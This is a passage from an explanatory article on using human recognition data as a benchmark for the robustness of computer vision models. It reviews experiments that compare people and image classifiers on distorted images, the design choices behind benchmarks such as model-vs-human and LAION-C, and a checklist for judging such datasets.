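# Human recognition data as a benchmark for the robustness of computer vision models

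## Why compare vision models with people on degraded images

Computer vision models can name the object in a clear photograph about as well as a person can, or better. Grainy, blurred or faded photographs are harder, but people still recognize objects in them rather well. Since 2017, several research groups have shown people degraded pictures, recorded every answer, and run models on pictures degraded in the same way. The human answers give anyone a fixed benchmark for scoring new models.

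One result shows why model scores alone were not enough. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network on photographs with uniform noise, which makes every pixel brighter or darker by a random amount within fixed limits. The network named objects in new photographs with the same noise more accurately than people did. On salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels fully black or fully white, its accuracy fell close to chance, which is about 6% with 16 possible answers. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed in the same way on uniform noise. The two kinds of noise look much alike, but the group did not formally test people on salt-and-pepper noise, so the belief that people would cope equally well with both rests on an informal look at the images.

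### Classifiers, ImageNet and the human score

The networks in this experiment were image classifiers. A classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and scores each category on a fixed list, and the highest-scoring category is its answer. A deep neural network (DNN), a model with many layers of simple computing units, learns how to get from pixels to categories instead of following a rule written by a person. Its settings start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them over many labelled examples until the right category tends to score highest.

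For a decade most of those examples came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. An annual competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. The organisers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right category was not among a model's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017.

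*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first network with a lower error rate on ImageNet than the human figure, at 4.94% against 5.1%. The human figure came from a single annotator, who labelled 1,500 images after practising on the categories, with 13 example pictures of each to hand. Many human errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among the 120 dog breeds on the list, or from overlooking that a category existed. The paper warned that the result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, since the network still failed on some images that people find easy.

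### What familiar test images leave open

The competition's test images came from the same kinds of source as its training images, which limits what we can conclude from a high score. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes were moved around, because it had learned their positions and ignored their form. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (moons are smaller). We could not find out which rule a network had learned by testing it on more pictures of the same sort.

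Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a classifier can identify most cows by detecting grass, but then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

The familiar test is still a fair guide to which of two models is better on ordinary photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets built by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but the models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same. The test is a poor guide, however, to how well a model will do on other kinds of images.

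Researchers call images out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ systematically from the data a model was trained on. Distorting ordinary photographs is a convenient way to produce them. Distortions are controlled changes, such as noise, blur or lower contrast, that don't change the correct label. Most distortions come in several strengths, and each combination of distortion and strength is one condition of an experiment.

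### The first comparisons, 2016 to 2018

In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four leading networks of the time on images with blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression damage. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. Blur destroys information, so any observer, human or machine, must lose some accuracy. Because the study had no human participants, it was hard to tell how much of the networks' loss was unavoidable.

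In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) saw no easy way to calculate whether degraded images still contain enough information for recognition, so they turned to people as a second recognition system. They reasoned that if people fail on the same images as the networks, the images may simply be hard, but if people succeed, the information is still there and the networks are failing to use it.

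In one study, 15 people recruited online sorted pictures of dogs into ten breeds, under five strengths of blur and five of noise. Each picture appeared first at its strongest distortion and came back in a milder version only after a wrong answer, so that nobody could recognise a distorted picture from memory of the clean one. People and networks were roughly equally accurate on clean images, but people were much more accurate on distorted ones, even compared with networks that had received extra training on the same distortion. The errors of people and networks hardly correlated, though that estimate was shaky because people made few errors at the mild levels.

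These participants had unlimited time and could see example pictures of each breed on the screen. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) removed both advantages. Eight people in a laboratory saw each image for a tenth of a second, too briefly to move their eyes, though the categories were easier (flamingo, llama, crocodile and the like). Even with so little viewing time, people far outperformed networks trained on clean images. Networks with extra training on the distortion came close to them, except at the strongest levels of distortion. The human lead over these specially trained networks thus depended a good deal on the task.

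*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) reported laboratory measurements the same year, using 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. Its results for uniform noise show how suddenly the networks' accuracy fell. In the right-hand column, the noise shifts each pixel by at most a tenth of the range from black to white.

| Observer | Correct without noise | Correct with moderate noise |
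|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

Two of the three networks were more accurate than people on clean images, but all three fell far behind people as the images were degraded. A ranking based only on clean images would therefore have wrongly suggested that those two networks would also do better than people on degraded ones.

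The 2018 study extended this work to twelve distortions and 82,880 trials. In each trial, one person saw one image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern meant to cut short further processing in the brain, and then chose one of the 16 categories. Each experiment usually had five or six participants. The study compared their responses with those of ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, three networks that other groups had already trained on ImageNet.

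| Distortion | What it does to the image | Human lead |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removes colour | None to speak of |
| Opponent colours | Replaces each colour by its opposite, at the same brightness | None to speak of |
| Low contrast | Narrows the range between dark and light | Small |
| Power equalisation | Gives all images the same balance of coarse and fine detail | Small |
| Phase noise | Randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up the image | Small |
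| Uniform noise | Adds a random amount to each pixel | Large |
| Low-pass filtering | Blurs the image | Large |
| High-pass filtering | Removes coarse structure and keeps fine edges | Large |
| Rotation | Turns the image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | Large |
| Eidolons (three versions) | Scrambles the image, roughly as things look at the edge of vision | Large |

In the 2017 measurements, the networks were more accurate than people on undistorted colour photographs, and VGG-16 roughly matched people's accuracy as contrast fell. At 1% of normal contrast, where people were guessing, VGG-16 still classified 17.5% of the images correctly.

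Dodge and Karam called the comparison in the Tübingen group's 2017 study unfair because people have spent their lives looking through rain, fog and bad light, whereas the networks had trained mostly on clean photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had an answer in the eidolons, which hardly anyone sees outside a vision laboratory. At the strength where the gap was widest, people got 75.3% of them right and the networks 38.3% on average. This answer is good for eidolons but weaker for blur, which people who wear glasses see when they take them off.

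### Favourite answers

As the images got worse, the networks also increasingly gave the same few answers. Under fairly strong uniform noise in the 2017 experiments, AlexNet labelled 92% of all images "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.5% "dog". In the 2018 study, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle" under strong uniform noise and shifted towards "dog" or "bird" under phase noise. Dodge and Karam had seen the same pattern, with answers concentrated on one or two dog breeds.

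Geirhos and colleagues put a number on the drift with the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the share of answers that go to category x. With 16 categories, H is 4 bits when the answers spread evenly and 0 when they are all the same. People stayed near 4 bits even when they were mostly wrong. AlexNet and GoogLeNet came close to 0 under the heaviest noise.

Accuracy alone does not separate a network that always answers "bottle" from an observer who guesses at random. If the test set has sixteen categories with equally many images in each, both get one image in sixteen right on average.

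The categories that networks favoured differed between networks and between distortions, and did not match the category frequencies in ImageNet. The pattern therefore can't be explained as guessing the most common training category when an image gives no useful information. The 2018 group also could not remove the pattern by drawing answers at random in proportion to the network's scores. When they flattened the scores of a related network, ResNet-50, until its answers were as evenly spread as people's, its accuracy under moderate noise fell below 10%, against 75% for people. One guess at the cause, from the 2017 paper, is that networks treat noise as part of the object's surface while people see it as a layer in front, but none of these experiments tested that idea.

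### Three uses of human data

The 2018 group released its images and human responses in the hope that they "may provide a new useful benchmark for improving DNN robustness". Researchers still use the data as a benchmark, for example in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026). But "benchmark" can mean several things here, and a model that does well in one sense can do badly in another.

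Human data can prove that a level of robustness is attainable. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) concluded from their own results that good performance on many different distortions is "in principle, possible", because people coped with all of them, including some they had surely never met. A few people who can do the task are enough to make this argument. If people fail, however, a machine may still succeed, as VGG-16 did at 1% contrast. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found people reliably above chance in 54 of 65 distorted conditions from a later set of human measurements, so the other 11 offer no such proof.

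A developer may instead treat human accuracy as a minimum to be reached. Higher accuracy is welcome, and in medicine or other safety-critical work it may be the whole aim, as the 2020 paper on shortcuts points out. The minimum depends on how people were tested, because accuracy after a 200-millisecond glimpse is not the best a person can do. It also becomes less useful once models pass it. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), the best of 52 models exceeded people who saw the images briefly on most of the 17 image sets. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues designed six deliberately outlandish distortions and gave people two and a half seconds per image, and the best models matched or beat the best human participants. The large human leads measured in 2018 are therefore specific to the networks of that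 time.

The most demanding use of human data is to test whether a model behaves as people do. This suits vision scientists who want a model of human sight, and anyone who wants a machine to fail where a person would expect it to. A model can be too good for this purpose, because naming an object that people cannot make out counts as a mismatch. Li and colleagues conclude that higher scores on their test now indicate less human-like vision.

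Testing whether a model matches people's pattern of errors also places more demands on the data. The 2018 experiments drew a new random selection of images for each participant, which is enough to measure average accuracy and detect a drift towards answering "bottle", but not enough to test whether people and a model get the same images wrong. The 2021 team therefore collected 85,120 new trials in which several people saw the same images. The agreement among people in those trials provides a natural upper reference for models, and Xu and colleagues found in 2026 that no model they tested came near it.

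## Collecting human responses that can serve as a benchmark

Geirhos and colleagues released their 17 image sets and the human responses to them in 2021 as a benchmark called model-vs-human. The procedure dates from their 2018 experiments and comes from psychophysics, the controlled measurement of how people's responses depend on a stimulus. Most of its details are meant to make people and models comparable, and some can shift human accuracy by several percentage points.

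### One trial in the laboratory

In the 2018 experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square appeared in the middle of a grey screen for 300 milliseconds to direct the observer's gaze there. The image then appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise for another 200, and the observer had 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 icons. A set of 1,280 trials took 47 minutes, not counting breaks.

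The 16 answers were five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, knife, clock, oven and keyboard). People looking at a photograph of a German shepherd usually think "dog" first, and few know the names of a hundred breeds, so using ImageNet's 1,000 categories would have tested their vocabulary as much as their eyesight. To find everyday categories, the group started with the 91 in another image collection, Microsoft COCO. They matched ImageNet's categories to these using WordNet, a dictionary database that records, for instance, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. They kept 16 categories that were unambiguous and had enough images.

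Observers had to choose one of the 16 categories and guess if they were unsure. A classifier always gives an answer, so people should too. Otherwise a cautious person would score worse than a bold one with equally good sight. In the 2018 experiments, people failed to click in time on 1.91% of trials, and these trials counted as errors.

Forced choice also makes the task easier than naming things in everyday life. Kul and Wills (2026) tested both forced choice and free naming in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*. When people chose from ten categories after seeing each picture for 50 milliseconds, the best model, CoCa, was slightly more accurate than they were. In another experiment, people typed any word they liked, while CoCa chose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. People were then more accurate than CoCa on objects cut out from their backgrounds (83%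 vs. 75%) and about as accurate on whole pictures (71% vs. 70%). Some of the object categories changed between the two experiments, so the response format may not fully explain the difference in results.

Every category came up equally often at every strength of distortion, so nobody gained by favouring one answer.

The 200-millisecond limit makes human viewing more comparable to the way most image classifiers work. These networks are feedforward, meaning that information passes through their layers once, from pixels to answer. The brain also has feedback connections from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which have more influence the longer a person looks. Two hundred milliseconds allows only a single glance. The noise shown afterward, called a backward mask, has roughly the same balance of coarse and fine detail as an ordinary photograph. It limits the influence of feedback but may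 not remove it entirely.

The screen and the viewing distance also affect what people see. Monitors don't emit light in strict proportion to the pixel values in an image file, so an image at 3% contrast may look fainter on one screen than on another. Laboratories therefore measure the light and calibrate the screen. A fixed viewing distance keeps the image, and any blur or grain in it, at a constant size on the retina. In a 2021 experiment, participants sat 107 centimetres from the screen. Each image was about 5.6 centimetres across and covered three degrees of the visual field, small enough to fall on the sharp centre of vision.

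Geirhos and colleagues tested each participant's eyesight and gave each person 320 practice trials on undistorted images. A beep marked mistakes during practice, but not during the experiment. Feedback during the experiment could have helped people learn to recognize distorted images, which would have made the comparison with a model that had never trained on the distortion unfair.

People and models should also get exactly the same pixels. In the first half of the 2018 experiments, people saw images of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks saw only the central 224 by 224. In 2021, both saw images of 224 by 224 pixels. File format may also matter. Three people who repeated the 2018 contrast experiment with images free of JPEG compression were 2.68 percentage points more accurate, though they had also had some practice by then.

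The networks still had one advantage, because they had already seen clean versions of the photographs, with the correct labels, in ImageNet's training set. This helped them on clean images and probably somewhat on distorted ones, which makes the large human leads of 2018 more striking.

### Turning 1,000 outputs into 16 answers

A network trained on ImageNet gives each of 1,000 classes a probability, and these add up to 1. The 16 everyday categories cover 227 of the classes, and experimenters ignore the rest. They have to combine the probabilities within each category into a single score, for example by merging all the dog breeds into "dog". Geirhos and colleagues added the probabilities up in 2018 and averaged them in 2021.

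The choice can change the answer. Suppose a network can recognize ten kinds of dog, two kinds of cat and five kinds of chair, and someone shows it a blurred picture of a cat.

| Category | Subclasses | Probability of each | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0.05 | **0.50** | 0.05 |
| Cat | 2 | 0.20 and 0.15 | 0.35 | **0.175** |
| Chair | 5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Summing the subclass probabilities gives "dog", although no single breed got more than 0.05, while averaging them gives "cat". If the picture were so blurred that all 17 subclasses got the same probability, summing would still give "dog", but the three categories would have equal averages.

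The average is the better choice for a balanced test. The network learned from 1,000 categories that were about equally common, so for each subclass k its output p(k | x) reflects a starting assumption of 1/1000. In the experiment, each of the 16 categories has a starting probability of 1/16. If category c has n subclasses and they are equally common, each starts at 1/(16n). To correct the network's outputs, one divides each by the old starting probability and multiplies it by the new one:

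score(c) ∝ Σ p(k | x) × 1000 / (16n) ∝ (1/n) Σ p(k | x),

where the sum runs over the subclasses of c. The right-hand side is the average. The sum corresponds to a test in which dogs are five times as common as cats because the network knows five times as many kinds of them.

The summing may therefore partly explain the answers the networks gave most often in 2018. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so a network that is uncertain under phase noise will tend to answer "dog". But the summing can hardly explain why ResNet-152 answered "bottle" under uniform noise.

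Another option is to replace the network's last layer with a new one trained on the everyday categories. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this because it involves many choices that could affect the result. In one small network, ShuffleNet, the last layer holds more than half of the parameters. Kul and Wills retrained the last layer of most of their models for the forced-choice task. CoCa was trained on images paired with text and has no such layer, so they gave it the category names and took the name that best matched the image as its answer.

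### Why people have to see the same images

In the 2018 experiment, each person saw a separate random selection from a pool of 213,555 images. An unlucky selection could therefore affect only one person's results, but any two people had few images in common. One could still run a model on each person's images and count how often the model and the person were both wrong. But without a second person's answers to the same images, one can't tell whether a disagreement is due to the model or to that person's peculiarities.

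The 85,120 trials in the 2021 benchmark of Geirhos and colleagues, where everyone in an experiment saw the same images, break down as follows.

| Image set | Observers | Images per observer | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve distortions from 2018 | 4 for each | 1,120 or 1,280 | 59,520 |
| Sketches | 7 | 800 | 5,600 |
| Photographs restyled as paintings | 5 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Edges only | 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
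| Silhouettes | 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Shape of one object, texture of another | 10 | 1,280 | 12,800 |

The last three sets, with 16,000 trials, came from earlier experiments. The paper's figure of 90 observers is the total over all 17 sets, so anyone who took part in two of them counts twice. For most distortions, researchers measure agreement between people using four observers, or six pairs. Where a distortion has eight strengths, each person saw 160 images at each strength, ten from every category, which is a small sample for some of the statistics researchers calculate.

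### A few people in a laboratory or many online

Small numbers of observers, such as the four here, are normal in psychophysics. A person who does 1,280 trials provides a whole curve of accuracy against distortion strength, and each further person repeats the experiment. If all four curves fall at the same point, individual differences are unlikely to be the reason. In the laboratory, Geirhos and colleagues could also control the timing to the millisecond and make sure that nobody was doing something else at the same time. But four people can't show how much human vision varies. The 2018 observers were all students aged 19 to 28, and one was an author of the paper.

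In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) collected 927,296 trials from 1,472 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They report about 150 trials per person, though their totals give an average of 630. The images showed computer models of 24 objects, randomly rotated and pasted onto unrelated backgrounds that gave no clue to the object. People saw each image for 100 milliseconds, then chose between two objects, such as a zebra and a dog.

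Five macaque monkeys did the same task on tablets in their home cages, for drops of juice. They completed 836,117 trials in about three months.

With so many trials, the group could measure the difficulty of individual images. They concentrated on 240 of their 2,400 images, and each of these 240 received about 1,424 human responses. They pooled the responses as if they all came from one person, the "archetypal human". For each image, they calculated how well this pooled person told the object from the alternatives and subtracted the average for that object. The remainder showed, for example, which pictures of a dog were harder to recognize than others.

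They then correlated these difficulties with those of other observers, correcting for noise in the data:

ρ̃ = ρ(m, h) / √(ρ(m, m) × ρ(h, h)).

Here ρ(m, h) is the plain correlation between an observer m and the pooled human h. The other two terms measure how well each one's results correlate between two random halves of its own trials. An exact copy of the pooled human should score 1, however noisy the data. Five further people, who did about 53,000 trials each, scored 0.96 as a group, the monkeys scored 0.77, and the most human-like network, Inception-v3, scored 0.62. In comparisons of whole objects that ignored differences between images, the networks of the time were about as close to people as the monkeys were, and the mismatch appeared only at the level of single images.

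Pooling responses can hide differences between people. If people get an image right 70% of the time, each person may succeed on 70% of attempts, or 70% of people may always succeed while the rest never do. Rajalingham and colleagues could not test whether a model that differed from the pooled responses might still resemble one particular person.

Online studies can also measure how individuals differ. Kul and Wills had 398 people classify the same 270 pictures twice, with a five-minute break in between during which they solved anagrams. A difference between two people that appears in both sessions is more likely to reflect how they see than to be due to chance.

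Screens are harder to control online than in a laboratory. Rajalingham and colleagues could only estimate that their images covered six to eight degrees of the visual field, assuming that people sat at a normal distance. They cite earlier studies in which online and laboratory results agreed. That agreement is reassuring for clear images of objects, but much less so for an image at 1% contrast, which may be invisible on one laptop and faint but recognizable on another.

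Participants' pay need not decide whether to run a study in a laboratory or online. The 2021 team spent €647.50 on laboratory participants, some of whom took course credit instead of money. An online study with 148 people, published in 2025, cost $3,860. A laboratory also needs a good monitor, a dark room and someone to run the sessions.

### How long people may look

A limit of 200 milliseconds is fair for comparing people with a feedforward network when both get one quick pass over the image. People can do better with more time, as they did in every comparison Kul and Wills made.

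| Task | Short viewing | Longer viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from ten categories | 86% (50 ms) | 92% (200 ms) |
| Naming freely, cut-out objects | 83% (50 ms) | 96% (no limit) |
| Naming freely, whole pictures | 71% (50 ms) | 94% (no limit) |

In the first task, viewing time also affected whether people or models were more accurate. At 50 milliseconds, CoCa and two other recent models were slightly more accurate than people. At 200 milliseconds, people matched CoCa and were more accurate than at least one of the other two.

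Extra viewing time can help much more when an object is in an unusual pose. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed 24 people computer-generated objects, some upright and some turned at unusual angles. Half of the people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a mask, and all of them chose between two names for the object. Everyone then repeated the task with no time limit. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time were 98.9% accurate, though they took only about two seconds per image, while the best of five image classifiers was 70.1% accurate. At 40 or 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy fell towards that of the classifiers.

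The choice of images put the networks at some disadvantage. Of the 96 rotated images, 45 were included because a network called EfficientNet had got them wrong. Ollikka and colleagues left EfficientNet out of the comparison and looked separately at the images it had got right. People were still nearly perfect on those, and the best classifier reached 82%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that handles text and images, scored 97.7% on all the rotated objects, so by 2024 one model had come close to the accuracy of people with unlimited time.

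A test that showed the images only briefly would have missed most of the human advantage here. It would have been the right way to test whether hurried people make the same mistakes as networks, and in this study they did not.

Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, limited the time to answer and left the image on the screen. They reasoned that a model has access to the image for as long as it computes, so people should too. The 148 people in this online study had to click on one of the 16 everyday categories when they heard a beep, which came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds after the image appeared. The beep keeps people from taking longer over difficult images, which would make it hard to separate the effect of time from that of difficulty.

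Accuracy rose steadily with the time allowed, for clear, noisy and blurred images alike. At 500 milliseconds it was close to chance, partly because people could hardly move the mouse to the correct button in time. Each image appeared with only one of the five deadlines, so the data show how average accuracy grows with time, but not how responses to a single image change.

The study compared people with networks that can answer after different amounts of computation. The best network, CascadedNet, followed the human curve well on clear images. With noise or blur, its highest accuracy dropped to as little as 20% of what people achieved on clear images without time pressure, while people's highest accuracy never fell below 40% of that baseline.

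### When the label is wrong

An answer counts as an error when it differs from the label, but labels can be wrong or ambiguous. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) planned to test people with viewing times as short as 8.3 milliseconds, but first they checked the images from the earlier experiments. Of the 3,259 images that people had seen without distortion, 788 had been misclassified by at least one person, and at least 74 of those (about 9%) had ambiguous labels.

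Nine per cent is a small share, but these images can make people and networks appear to differ in vision even if both recognise the same objects. Suppose a photograph labelled "truck" shows a car next to a truck. If most people answer "car", they are all marked wrong, and this shared "error" raises the measured agreement between people. A network trained on the same photograph may have learned to answer "truck", which is marked right. Ambiguity can also affect a whole category. Subramanian and colleagues suspect that "oven" was hard for people because ImageNet's ovens include microwaves and grills.

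Klein and colleagues cut the list to eight clear categories, looked through about 8,000 images and removed every ambiguous one. Networks and people with enough viewing time then made too few mistakes on undistorted images for their errors to be compared reliably, so the group had to add noise or blur to get enough genuine errors. Some of the errors in earlier studies had come from ambiguous images.

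Kul and Wills used a stricter filter for their later experiments and kept only pictures that all eight volunteers had named correctly. That removes bad labels, but it also removes pictures that some people find hard. Human accuracy on the remaining pictures will be higher than on a random selection, so the filter biases the comparison in people's favour.

### A checklist for judging a dataset

- Did several people see each image with the same distortion at the same strength? If not, use the data for average accuracy only.
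- Can you download every single response, with the name of the image file and a code for the person? Published averages are not enough to compare errors.
- Did people and models get the same crop, size and file format? If the files differ, run the model again on the ones that people saw.
- How long was the image visible, and did a mask follow? A claim that a model "beats humans" should come with the viewing time.
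- How many answers could people choose from? Chance is 50% with two and about 6% with 16, so raw accuracies from the two kinds of test are not comparable.
- How did the model's outputs become one of those answers? Try both the sum and the average. If the ranking of models changes, report both.
- What happened to missing answers? Geirhos and colleagues counted them as errors in 2018, Subramanian and colleagues replaced them with random categories, and Ollikka and colleagues left out a few images for which Gemini gave no answer.
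- Did anyone measure the screen and the viewing distance? This matters most for low contrast, blur and fine noise.
- Did a model help to choose the images? If so, leave that model out of the comparison, and check the images it got right separately from those it got wrong.
- Could the models have trained on the original photographs? For anything based on ImageNet's training set, the answer is usually yes.
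- Has anyone looked at the images that most people got "wrong"? An afternoon is enough to go through a few hundred of them.

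## Choosing the distortions and setting their difficulty

A benchmark's scores depend on which distortions it includes and how strong they are. Models tend to do well on distortions they were trained on. If a distortion is so strong that people can only guess, their errors can't be meaningfully compared with a model's.

### The 17 image sets in model-vs-human

The 2021 benchmark of Geirhos and colleagues combines the twelve distortions from their 2018 experiments with five changes that don't vary in strength, such as turning an object into a silhouette. The seventeen resulting image sets fall roughly into eight families.

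| Image sets | Strengths | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale; opponent colours | On or off | Whether recognition depends on colour |
| Low contrast; uniform noise | Contrast from 50% down to 1%; noise from ±3% to ±90% of the range from black to white | Whether an observer can pick out a weak or partly hidden object |
| Low-pass and high-pass filtering | Seven strengths each | Whether coarse structure alone, or fine edges alone, are enough |
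| Phase noise; power equalisation | Shifts of up to 30 to 180 degrees; on or off | Whether recognition depends on the position or the strength of the wave patterns in an image |
| Eidolons I, II and III | Eight strengths each | Whether an observer can cope with a scrambled layout |
| Rotation | 90, 180 and 270 degrees | Whether an object has to be upright |
| Sketches; edges; silhouettes | One version each | Whether shape is enough without texture |
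| Photographs restyled as paintings; shape of one object with the texture of another | One version each | Whether an observer goes by shape when the texture is no help or misleading |

Some sets combine more than one distortion. The uniform-noise set also tests low contrast, because Geirhos and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale and cut their contrast to 30% before adding the noise. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, every pixel then lay between 0.35 and 0.65, which left room for noise of up to 0.35 in either direction. The two highest noise strengths still pushed some pixels past black or white (17.2% of them at ±0.6 and 44.4% at ±0.9), and the program clipped these to 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues found that people were significantly less accurate on the set's noise-free images than on ordinary greyscale photographs.

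Phase noise shifts the positions of the wave patterns that make up an image, and power equalisation evens out their strength. Each leaves the other property unchanged. At 180 degrees of phase noise, the positions are completely random, but people still did slightly better than chance.

The three eidolon sets differ in how much local structure they keep. In Eidolon I, small regions stay intact while the overall layout breaks up. In Eidolon III, the small regions break up too, and Eidolon II lies in between.

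The edges, silhouettes and texture conflicts come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), who started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background. They made silhouettes by filling in the outlines with black, and used an edge-finding program to make something like line drawings. People recognized the objects in both much better than four networks of the time did. This could mean that the networks needed texture, but a line drawing also looks unlike any photograph in ImageNet, so the unfamiliar style alone may explain their errors.

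To separate these explanations, the group made 1,280 pictures that still looked roughly like photographs but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only objects and textures that all four networks had recognised when shown separately, so an inability to recognise the cat could not explain why a network answered "elephant". When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the network ResNet-50.

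These pictures are an odd choice for a benchmark of distortions because the participants were told that there was no right answer. Unlike blurring, giving a cat an elephant's skin arguably changes the correct answer. Scoring accuracy on this set therefore requires first deciding that the shape counts as correct.

The benchmark's scores exclude the mildest condition of each of the twelve distortions, because it hardly tests robustness, and every condition in which people were right less than 20% of the time. This leaves 41 of the 73 conditions. Each of the 17 sets counts equally.

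### When a distortion is no longer new

For years the standard test of robustness was ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet's photographs. These distortions were mostly new to networks trained only on ImageNet. But many later models trained on LAION, a collection of hundreds of millions of images and captions from the web, where blurred, grainy and badly compressed pictures are common. When Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, they easily found similar pictures.

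A high score on blurred images may then show only that a model has learned to deal with blur. It is weak evidence of how the model would handle a distortion that was absent from its training data. The 2018 network that beat people on uniform noise but failed on salt-and-pepper noise is an extreme example.

Drawings and paintings raise the same problem. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. One was trained on a broad sample of LAION and the other only on natural images. Relative to their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the two were about equally robust on other natural images, but the version trained only on natural images was much less robust on renditions such as drawings. Adding renditions to its training data nearly doubled its performance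 on them. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to drawings therefore came from training on drawings.

The sketches in model-vs-human are therefore a weaker test for web-trained models than for the ImageNet networks they were chosen to test. Geirhos and colleagues noticed this problem in 2021. They thought CLIP had probably seen many greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but few if any eidolons or pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

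Familiar distortions are still useful. People have also seen plenty of blur, and we can still test whether a model makes the same mistakes as they do on blurred images.

### LAION-C: six distortions made to be unfamiliar

For their LAION-C benchmark, Li and colleagues designed distortions so artificial that they were unlikely to appear even in training data collected from the web. Each distortion has five levels of strength.

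| Distortion | What it does to the image | From weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar colour | Tiles get larger |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and moves its colour channels apart | 4 to 20 shifted regions |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes | 224 to 60 columns of strokes |
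| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles, stars and other figures | 150 to 1,000 figures |
| Stickers | Covers the image with small pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Makes the squares of a 14 by 14 grid alternately lighter and darker | Small to extreme changes in brightness |

The group applied these to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which models normally don't train on. The photographs were split evenly among 16 categories, with 273 in each, and yielded 131,040 distorted images. The categories differ from those in model-vs-human and include snakes, fruit and musical instruments. The group removed ambiguous photographs by hand and set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized model could only guess.

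They offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C:

- **Examples on the web.** Pictures resembling ImageNet-C's distortions were easy to find in LAION.
- **Difficulty.** The same models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories.
- **Distance.** A network turned each image into a list of numbers, and the group compared the averages and spread of these numbers between collections. This measure, the Fréchet inception distance, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

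Together these make a reasonable case, but none of them shows that the new distortions were absent from the training data. The search only established that the old ones were present. Images can be difficult because the distortion has destroyed information, and not only because they are unfamiliar. The distance compares whole collections, so a few thousand glitched pictures among hundreds of millions would hardly affect it. Pictures like those in the new dataset do exist elsewhere. Mosaics made of small photographs are a common poster design, and the code for the Glitched images was based on a public program for creating glitch effects.

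#### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students took part in the human experiment (a twentieth was excluded for being extremely tired). Each classified 600 images, for a total of 11,400 trials. An image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, over twelve times as long as in the 2018 experiments, and the participant then had two seconds to click on a category. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each distortion. The "best person" in the table below is the best of that group.

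The group tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five distortion strengths. Its "best model" is the best of the 16 classifiers for which the paper gives full results.

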